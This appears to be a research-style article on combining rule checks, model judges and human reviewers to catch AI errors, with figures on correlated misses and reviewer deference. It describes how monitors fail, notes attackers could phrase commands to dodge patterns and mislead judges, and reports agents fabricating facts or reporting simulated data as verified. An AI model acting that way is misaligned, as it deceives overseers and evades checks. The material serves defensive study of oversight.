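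If submissions double while reviewers' hours stay the same, reviewers must either spend half as long on each or leave half unread. The survey describes how reviewers decide what to read and when, but it doesn't measure whether they spend less time on each submission or skip some, or how many errors they miss as a result. Two thirds of respondents want an AI-written change to pass its tests before they read it, and 57 per cent want a clear description of its purpose. About 65 per cent postpone or skip changes with vague, generic descriptions, and half do the same with very large changes that haven't been split up.

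Respondents also estimated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation once it had passed its automatic tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
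| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Programmers say they trust AI-written changes less in every category, although the true differences may be smaller. The question about AI authors always came second and referred specifically to a human explanation, which may have prompted doubts.

The figure for added tests is more concerning than the others. Three fifths of respondents would probably accept AI-written tests without further explanation once the automatic checks pass, but a test that checks nothing also passes. One respondent had stopped skimming generated tests because they often missed important cases while making the program look thoroughly tested. If a reviewer approves a weak test, the deterministic checks become weaker for every later change.

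A programmer who directly supervises a coding agent faces the same problem at a faster pace. The agent asks permission to run a command or edit a file, the programmer approves or refuses, and a few seconds later another request arrives. Most requests are harmless, so approving them by habit nearly always turns out well. Approving also takes one keystroke, while working out what an unfamiliar command does may take minutes.

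A programmer who approves most requests may still be reading them. Somebody who approves 95 of 100 may have correctly refused the only five bad ones, or may have refused five good ones and approved five that would delete files. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which requests deserved refusal. A fall in approval time over a long session would be better evidence of fatigue, but it could also mean that the programmer had learned to recognise familiar commands.

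### Invented citations

Some errors should not be left to a human reader to catch, because the evidence of them is outside the document. Suppose a law firm uses an AI system to draft a brief, and the draft cites a court decision that doesn't exist. The citation has a plausible case name, a real court, and a year in the right format, so a senior lawyer who reads the brief for its argument sees nothing wrong. A second lawyer who reads the same pages has no more evidence.

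Either lawyer could look up every citation, but if 99 in 100 are genuine, this is a search for a rare target, and so tedious that they may skip some. A program can compare each citation with a database of court decisions in seconds, and it checks the last one as thoroughly as the first. This shows whether a decision with that name, court and year exists. If the database holds the full text, a second rule can check that a quoted sentence appears in the decision.

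Neither rule can show that the decision supports the argument. The brief may cite a real case for the principle that a buyer can withhold payment after a late delivery, even though the court held that the buyer in that case could not. Or it may quote the decision accurately, but from a judge who dissented. These are errors of meaning, so a person or a model judge has to read both the decision and the brief.

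Legal databases can omit recent or unpublished decisions, so a citation-checking program should send any citation it can't find to a person instead of deleting it from the brief. A lawyer who sees a green tick beside a citation may assume that someone has checked the argument too, although the program has confirmed only that the case exists.

### Routing each item to an AI or a person

When an AI and a person can both judge an output, one may still do better than the other on certain items. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

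The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It divided a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs gave it, the confidence was 0.61.

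The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and they could search online. Individually, they were right 75.1 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the five or so people who rated each sentence was right 80.6 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 87.7 per cent.

The AI lost its advantage on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less. It was right on 60.5 per cent of them, while the human majority was right on 71.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority for those sentences and the AI for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent and required people to rate only 15 per cent of the sentences.

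| Arrangement | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

The gain from unassisted routing is about 30 sentences. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. But routing also beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

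Routing by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. Only about 111 of those were in the low-confidence group, and the other 125 or so never reached a person. A team using this arrangement would still need people to review a random sample of the confident verdicts, as with outputs that a judge accepts.

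### Deference to the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it, and the final row of the table comes from that test. They compared an unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's work. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. All nine assisted groups were warned that the AI could be wrong.

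The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. The 45 per cent figure was calculated from the other published results.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

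Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were much more accurate than without help when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Many evidently adopted a wrong verdict on sentences they would have judged correctly alone. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusions. They were more accurate than without help when the AI was right, and not measurably less accurate when it was wrong.

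Other attempts to prevent deference had mixed results. One group of raters saw an argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". They no longer repeated the AI's errors, but they also did no better when it was right, perhaps because they ignored such long texts. In another test, raters who saw the verdict still deferred to it, even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent right. Jain and colleagues also cite experiments by others in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it.

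The evidence that quotations helped is moderate. Quotations were the only one of nine forms of help to show a statistically significant overall benefit ($p = 0.023$). With nine comparisons, a result that strong could appear by chance up to about one time in five even if no form of help worked. The researchers then repeated the quotation test with 264 people, and the majority vote on the low-confidence sentences was right 84.5 per cent of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave the 91.3 per cent. However, this round had no unassisted group working at the same time, and people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

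A third round with the same pool of raters makes that explanation more likely. By then, the accuracy of individual raters working without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Routing still worked, with the AI and unassisted people together reaching 90.3 per cent. But the quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences ($p = 0.647$), and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

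Half of the apparent advantage of assisted over unassisted routing had therefore disappeared once the unassisted raters had more practice. The comparison is rough because the rounds collected different numbers of ratings per sentence. Still, a company that tests a review tool on new staff could easily keep a feature that makes the same people less accurate a few months later. To notice this, it would have to keep giving some reviewers outputs without the AI's advice and compare their accuracy with the others'.

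## Whether different layers miss the same errors

Sending sentences to people helped in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study because people did better than the AI on the sentences where the AI was unsure. It would not have helped if people had found those sentences just as hard. Similarly, when every output passes through several layers and any layer can reject it, an extra layer helps only if it catches errors the others miss, because an error gets through only if every layer misses it.

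### The joint miss rate

Let $a_i$ be the probability that layer A misses a particular error $i$, and $b_i$ the probability that layer B misses it. Suppose for now that nothing links the two verdicts on that error, so both layers miss it with probability $a_i b_i$. The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all errors, and the definition of covariance splits it into two parts:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a_i b_i] = E[a_i]\,E[b_i] + \operatorname{Cov}(a_i, b_i)$$

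Here $E$ means the average over errors. The product of the two overall miss rates, $E[a_i]\,E[b_i]$, equals the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently. The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose half the errors in a batch of contract records are wrong totals and half are wrong starting events for the payment period. Layer A misses 2 per cent of the wrong totals and 38 per cent of the wrong starting events, or 20 per cent overall. The table pairs Layer A with three possible second layers, each of which also misses 20 per cent overall.

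| Layer B | Misses of wrong totals | Misses of wrong starting events | Errors that both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same errors hard | 2% | 38% | 7.24% |
| Finds both kinds equally hard | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Finds the opposite errors hard | 38% | 2% | 0.76% |

If the layers missed errors independently, the joint miss rate would be 4 per cent in every row. When both layers find the same errors hard, the rate is $(0.02^2 + 0.38^2)/2 = 0.0724$, so the covariance adds 3.24 percentage points. When the errors that are hard for one layer are easy for the other, the rate is $0.02 \times 0.38 = 0.0076$, and the covariance subtracts the same amount. The number of errors that get through both layers therefore varies almost tenfold with the choice of partner, although all three partners have the same miss rate when tested alone.

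Layers can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with difficulty, such as a page missing from a scan that they all read. Let $c_i$ be the extra probability, beyond $a_i b_i$, that both layers miss error $i$. The joint miss rate is then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a_i]\,E[b_i] + \operatorname{Cov}(a_i, b_i) + E[c_i]$$

When two layers' false alarms overlap, they reject fewer correct outputs in total. Two layers that each reject 5 per cent of correct outputs will together reject 9.75 per cent if their false alarms are independent, but only 5 per cent if they always reject the same ones. Two layers that make very different mistakes may therefore let fewer errors through but create more unnecessary work.

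### Programs that fail together

The idea comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) credit the original model to Eckhardt and Lee (1985). Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. When one program fails on an input, the input was probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs difficult, which allows the covariance to be negative.

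*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

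Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of these joint failures came from the same misunderstanding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 tests and another 37, and the first program failed all 37 of those tests too. A shared mistake does not always make programs fail on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is unsafe when the computer rounds its numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 tests, but it made two or more fail together on only eight.

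About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they suggest is that testing had already removed most of the faults peculiar to one programmer, leaving subtle ones that many programmers make. The same could happen with supervision layers, since an early check removes the easy errors and hard errors that several layers miss then make up more of what remains.

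The experiment covered a single problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson claim only that the gain from writing several versions may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that there is no gain. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also report that several versions are clearly more reliable than one, but that researchers disagree about how much. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. A developer who has two AI agents write the same function and accepts the result when they agree will accept any mistake that both make in the same way.

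### Repeating one method or combining two

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to methods of finding faults in a single program. If the same method runs twice, $b_i$ equals $a_i$ and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative:

$$E[a_i^2] = E[a_i]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(a_i)$$

A second run therefore never helps more than independence predicts, and it helps less whenever some faults are harder to find than others. A deterministic check is the extreme case because its verdict never changes. Each $a_i$ is 0 or 1, so $a_i^2$ equals $a_i$ and a second run catches nothing new. A model judge can behave the same way. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge each of 200 short programs three times at temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's answers. The three verdicts were always identical for each program, so voting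 over three runs gave the same result as a single run.

Littlewood and colleagues used an experiment to illustrate how two methods combine. Psychologists had trained students to check railway signalling programs, and the results cover 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested it by running it. Each of two programs contained eight seeded faults, and the researchers recorded the share of readers and the share of testers who missed each fault. The table gives the average share of faults missed.

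| Method | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads the code | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One person tests it | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two people read it | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people test it | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reads and one tests, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One reads and one tests, from the rates for each fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |

On Program 2, a reader and a tester together missed fewer faults than they would have if their misses were independent, because readers and testers found different faults difficult. For example, 15 per cent of readers and 94 per cent of testers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of readers and 28 per cent of testers missed another. On Program 1, the covariance between readers' and testers' miss rates was slightly positive, but one reader and one tester still missed fewer faults than two readers or two testers.

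The model provides a general reason for this advantage. If two readers would miss as many faults as two testers, one reader and one tester can't do worse than either pair, and will do better unless exactly the same faults are difficult to catch with both methods. This isn't guaranteed when the two pairs aren't equally effective, and if one method is much better than the other, using it twice may be preferable.

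These joint miss rates were calculated, because nobody in the experiment both read and tested a program. Each program had only eight faults, so the difference between a slightly positive and a slightly negative covariance may be chance. The table also gives every fault equal weight. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same mathematics works if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. Weighting can change the result when both methods tend to miss the faults that cause the most failures.

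A test of the model with broad fault types is encouraging for anyone who records miss rates by failure class. Readers missed 70 per cent of faults connected with train subroutes (a way of labelling routes over the track), while testers missed 29 per cent. For other faults, readers missed 33 per cent and testers 55 per cent. Using only these four averages, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that a reader and a tester would both miss 18.8 per cent of faults over both programs, almost the same as the 18.9 per cent they got from the rates for individual faults. For two readers, the averages gave 20.7 per cent instead of 24.4 per cent, because they left out differences in difficulty between faults of the same type that affected both readers.

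### Inspection, testing and bug-finding tools

In 1987, Basili and Selby published an early experiment comparing inspection with testing on the same code. Runeson and Andrews reported a later one in *Detection or isolation of defects?* (2003). People who tested a program detected significantly more defects than people who inspected it, but testing took longer, and the difference was no longer significant after allowing for the time spent. Those who inspected the program traced a larger share of the defects they detected to their source in the code. The two methods found different defects, which Runeson and Andrews give as a reason to combine them.

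Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed ten such experiments and two case studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods*. They found the results somewhat inconclusive but still recommended inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code. They said only that the methods might complement each other.

Bug-finding tools use static analysis to search code for known patterns. In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017, first published in 2005), Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues ran three such tools on five Java projects, four of them from a telecommunications company. They also tested all five projects, and three developers reviewed one. The tools and the tests found no defects in common. The tools mostly found code that was hard to maintain, such as unused variables, while the tests found crashes and wrong results.

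In the reviewed project, the reviewers found every type of defect that the tools found, plus 17 types that the tools did not report. The tools did catch some individual defects that the reviewers missed, reporting seven unused variables where the reviewers had noticed one. The reviewers found eight unnecessary conditions where the tools found one, because recognising the others required following the program's logic. On average, about two thirds of the tools' warnings were false alarms, so a team that added the tools would have had many more reports to check.

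The lack of overlap between the defects found by tools and by tests is limited evidence that the two miss different errors. The tests found defects in only two of the five projects, partly because most of the software was already mature, and the single review was informal. More importantly, two methods can find different defects and still miss mostly the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 defects, a tool finds 10, and a tester finds 10 others. Both miss the remaining 80, close to the 81 expected if their misses were independent. Researchers can calculate a joint miss rate only if they know about the defects that neither method found, as they do when they seed the errors or label every case in advance.

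### A rule layer and model judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often five layers of checks on AI agents missed the same errors. Each layer read an agent's proposed action, such as a command to delete a database, before it ran, and could allow it, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a person for review. Of the 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. One layer was deterministic and compared the action's text with 174 patterns. The other four were model judges, one recorded as GPT-5.5 and three from Anthropic's Claude family (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

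If an escalation counts as a catch, the rule layer missed 13.4 per cent of the 560 dangerous actions, and Opus and Haiku each missed 10.5 per cent. If the rule layer's misses were independent of Opus's, 1.4 per cent of the actions would get past both, and seven actions (1.3 per cent) did. If the two model judges' misses were independent of each other, 1.1 per cent would get past both, but 29 actions (5.2 per cent) did.

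Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rule layer also missed 12 per cent, close to its miss rate on all dangerous actions. Haiku missed 49 per cent of them, nearly five times its usual rate.

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of errors. Each imagined layer has a miss rate $g$, the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the measure is

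$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln g}, \qquad g = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

For Haiku and Opus this gives $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3 layers, and for the rule layer and Opus it gives about 2.1. Two independent layers score 2, and a higher score means the layers share fewer misses than independent layers would. The lowest possible score is 1 if both layers have the same miss rate, and higher if their rates differ. The table shows some of Yang's results under two ways of counting escalations.

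| Layers | Joint misses, escalation counts as a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses, escalation counts as a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

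When an escalation counts as a miss, the rule layer and Opus together let through fewer dangerous actions than the four judges combined. Yang collected the three Claude judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions and found the same pattern, although some individual miss rates changed greatly. Sonnet 5 missed 95 actions in the first collection, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the second.

### Better rules that stopped nothing more

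Yang also added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule layer, which cut the layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting escalations as misses. But exactly the same dangerous actions still got past the rule layer and three judges combined, whichever three were used. Nearly all the actions the pack newly caught came from one collection of cases, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

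By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7 per cent of the dangerous actions on its own, but for each combination of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the judges had let through. That small benefit nearly disappeared when escalations counted as catches.

The cloud rules also show a weakness in the measure, which can fall even when the layers together protect just as well. In that collection, the rule layer and Haiku both missed the same two actions before and after the change, yet their score fell from 2.03 to 1.81 equivalent layers. The rule layer had improved on actions that Haiku already caught, so a larger share of its remaining misses overlapped with Haiku's, and the two layers looked less independent. A team that watched only this score could mistake the rule layer's improvement for a loss of protection.

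A high score doesn't show that a layer catches most errors either. The collection just described covers cloud services, databases and other areas that the standard rules were not written for, and an independent annotator confirmed its labels. The standard rule layer missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9 per cent. Even if those misses were independent of a judge's, the layer would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

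The rule layer missed only about 6 per cent on the other two collections, but those figures overstate its accuracy because Yang, who also developed the rule system, had tuned the rules on one collection and added more after finding gaps with the other. A rule layer's accuracy and apparent independence could both differ in a company whose agents do unfamiliar work.

Yang also ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another research team, and every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap in misses and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. On the original actions, pairs of the rule layer and a judge had scored between 0.86 and 1.10. The rule layer was still a better complement to a judge than another judge was, but its misses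 overlapped with the judges' misses much more on the code than on the original actions.

### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, far more than any other layer did. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if those escalations count as catches, which makes it the most accurate judge, but 9.8 per cent if they count as misses, which is typical of the judges.

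Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed, each time in favour of GPT-5.5 when escalations counted as catches. The choice affected GPT-5.5's accuracy, how strongly its misses seemed to overlap with those of the other judges, and whether using a judge from another company seemed to help. GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges missed, but it blocked only 13 of these and escalated the other eight. Pairs that included the rule layer let through significantly fewer actions than pairs of judges in either six or all twelve comparisons, depending on how escalations were counted. "Reversed" is a strong word for some of these changes, since the estimates changed in size but not direction, but a buyer comparing judges could easily have chosen a different one as a result.

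Yang had no human reviewers, so the study can't show which count is closer to the truth. The answer depends on how many of the escalated actions a person would recognise as dangerous. If reviewers recognised 80 per cent of them, about 9 of the 47 would get through. Together with the 8 that GPT-5.5 allowed, that would make the miss rate about 3 per cent. If reviewers approved most requests by habit, the rate would be much closer to 9.8 per cent.

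### What Yang's results leave open

Finding no overlap between the rule layer and the judges does not show that they are independent. These pairs had only two to 14 joint misses, depending on the judge and the way of counting, which is too few to rule out a fairly strong connection.

Yang tested this with the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rule layer misses an action the judge also misses, divided by the odds that it misses an action the judge catches. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang required the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs met this requirement. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All four pairs passed a looser test based on correlation. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, although their misses clearly overlapped, so Yang rejected that test as evidence of independence.

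It is also unclear why the judges' misses overlapped. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, and estimated that difficulty could explain 32 to 62 per cent of the overlap, depending on which layers went into the score and how escalations were counted. The rest could come from something the judges share, such as similar training, which would belong to the $c_i$ term of the formula, or the score may have measured difficulty badly.

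All the actions were written in advance, and no attacker adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the patterns can phrase a dangerous command so that none of them matches, and can put text in the same command to mislead the judge. An attacker who does both produces the joint misses that were rare among Yang's fixed cases. Yang cites one study, by Alotaibi and colleagues, that did use an adaptive attacker. It examined seven defences against attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. All seven depended on the same underlying model, and their failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs the study could measure.

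### Reviewers from different companies

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared misses in Yang's study. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek for 431 of the dangerous actions. With escalations counted as misses, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together provided only 1.26 equivalent layers, about the same as two Claude models.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, obtained a more favourable result for reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. When the same model reviewed each piece twice in new sessions, the two reviews together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent.

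The two models found somewhat different errors. Of the errors either model found, both found 41 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for two reviews by the same model. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than one from a different company. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, did no better as a reviewer than the model that wrote the work.

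Song's same-model results also rest on weaker records than the rest of the study. In one run, which Song excluded, 92 per cent of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so it was impossible to confirm that a model had written them. The remaining same-model reviews, which produced the 42.7 per cent figure, also have no raw model output to check against.

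Other work suggests that shared errors are common among language models generally. Song describes a study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). On one set of benchmarks, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may miss fewer errors but have a larger share of their misses in common.

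The 60 per cent figure covers only cases where both models are wrong and does not measure how often that happens. It matters most for a check that accepts an answer when two models agree, because such a check would catch two different wrong answers but miss two identical ones. For judges that only accept or reject, Yang's joint miss rates are more relevant. Yang also cites Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), who found that the more errors models shared, the worse they were at overseeing each other.

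### People and models

There is less evidence on whether people and model judges miss the same errors, but Jain and colleagues' published figures allow a rough calculation. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was wrong 39.5 per cent of the time. Individual raters who did not see the AI's output were wrong on 28.7 per cent of the sentences it had judged correctly and 38.5 per cent of those it had judged wrongly. The AI and a rater were therefore both wrong on about 15 per cent of the sentences, compared with 13 per cent if their errors were independent. Their errors overlapped more than chance would predict, but much less than those of Yang's judges.

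The overlap grew when raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They were then wrong on about 55 per cent of the sentences the AI had misjudged, so both were wrong on about 22 per cent of all the sentences. The sentences were the same as before, but seeing the verdict had linked the two judgements, which is the effect that $c_i$ measures. The percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the sentences were unusually difficult and the figures mix misses with false alarms. But an organisation that measures its reviewers and its judge separately, then shows the reviewers the judge's verdicts, can expect more joint misses than those measurements predict.

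## Assigning each kind of error to a layer

Two layers with the same overall catch rate can differ greatly in how many of the errors missed by a third layer they catch, so an organisation has to compare layers on each kind of error separately. It lists the kinds of error that occur, identifies which layers receive the evidence needed to detect each kind, and measures how often each layer catches it. It then keeps the layers that catch errors the others miss, decides what happens when a layer flags an error, and estimates how many errors still get through.

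Invented figures for the contract example can illustrate these steps. Suppose the company's system turns 10,000 documents from ten suppliers into database records, and 350 records are wrong. Of these, 200 contain an impossible value, such as a payment date earlier than the contract, and 100 come from a misread clause. The other 50 follow an outdated instruction. When a document gives no payment period, the system's instructions are to enter the supplier's standard one, but one supplier changed its standard terms in the spring. All 50 errors come from the 500 documents that supplier sent.

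### Listing the failure classes

The list should start with errors that people have already found, through corrections by accounts staff, complaints from suppliers and random review. Guessing in advance can miss the most common kind. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, used a language model to collect measurements of an optical property of crystals from published papers. In an early run, nearly half of the wrong entries were the right number in the wrong place, such as under the wrong label or measurement condition. A check for digits misread by text-recognition software, an obvious risk with old papers, would have accepted all of those entries.

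Manoj and colleagues sort errors by the trace each leaves in the data, because the trace determines which detector can find it. Sorting by symptom works poorly because errors with the same symptom can need different detectors. For example, a misread clause and an outdated instruction can both put 30 days in a record that should have 60. A judge that has the contract can detect the misread clause, but the outdated instruction creates no contradiction between the record and the contract.

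The list should also include roughly how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. A layer that catches 200 trivial errors may be less useful than one that catches five serious ones.

### Which layer has the evidence in time

A rule can find an impossible date from the record alone. Finding a misread clause requires the contract, which the judge receives. The new standard terms are in a letter that neither the rules nor the judge receives, so the judge can catch the outdated instruction only in the few documents that mention the change.

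*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an answer whose error could not be detected without its source. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge given only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

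Giving a judge the source improved its accuracy more than paying for a better judge did. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. They averaged each judge's accuracy on the two groups, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 per cent without the source, and between 77.5 and 79.5 per cent with it. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source text found 98 per cent of the errors that it found with the full text.

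AI agents often have evidence of an error and don't act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 68 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of the 68 (88 per cent). In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but went unmentioned, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

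The study also considered which controls would have received the evidence and been able to reach the fault. A run could have several qualifying controls but only one most direct control.

| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the fault | Runs in which it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start of the task | 64 (67%) | 17 |
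| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |

An independent judge would have covered the most faults, but the most common direct fix was requiring a source for every stored fact. In most of the runs where that was the direct fix, an agent had made up a fact. A program can reject a fact that has no source without judging whether it is true.

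The percentages come from a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which annotated every run and judged from the record whether a control would have reached the fault. People have not yet checked a sample of its work. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents with the controls in place, so the percentages are not catch rates. An added judge might ignore the evidence just as the agents did. In 88 runs, people had already marked the decisive mistake, and Claude placed the original fault within one step of it in 52 of them, which provides some outside support.

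The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many successful runs the same controls would have interrupted. The table also can't show how many failed runs each control caught that the others missed, because the judge and the fixed requirements may have caught many of the same runs.

A layer that receives the evidence must also be able to correct the error. In 29 runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the fault. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the problem returned. Restoring an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

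To prevent a wrong payment, the contract system has to catch the error before the payment is made. Rules and a judge can run before a record enters the database. If staff review records once a month, they will be too late to stop some wrong payments, but they can still discover that an instruction is outdated.

### Measuring catch rates with seeded errors

To measure how often each layer catches each kind of error, testers can take outputs that people have confirmed as correct, insert one known error in a copy of each, and run every layer on both versions. A layer's catch rate for a kind of error is the share of copies containing that error that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of originals it flags.

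*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied this method to AI agents that look up test results and order treatment in a simulated patient-record system. The study used 193 correct runs and 416 faulty copies, each containing one of eight kinds of error. A program checked every copy against written rules, and six model judges reviewed it separately. The table gives the percentage of errors caught.

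| Seeded error | Copies | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Decision that contradicts a test result | 60 | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
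| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| All errors | 416 | 71 | 84 | 87 |

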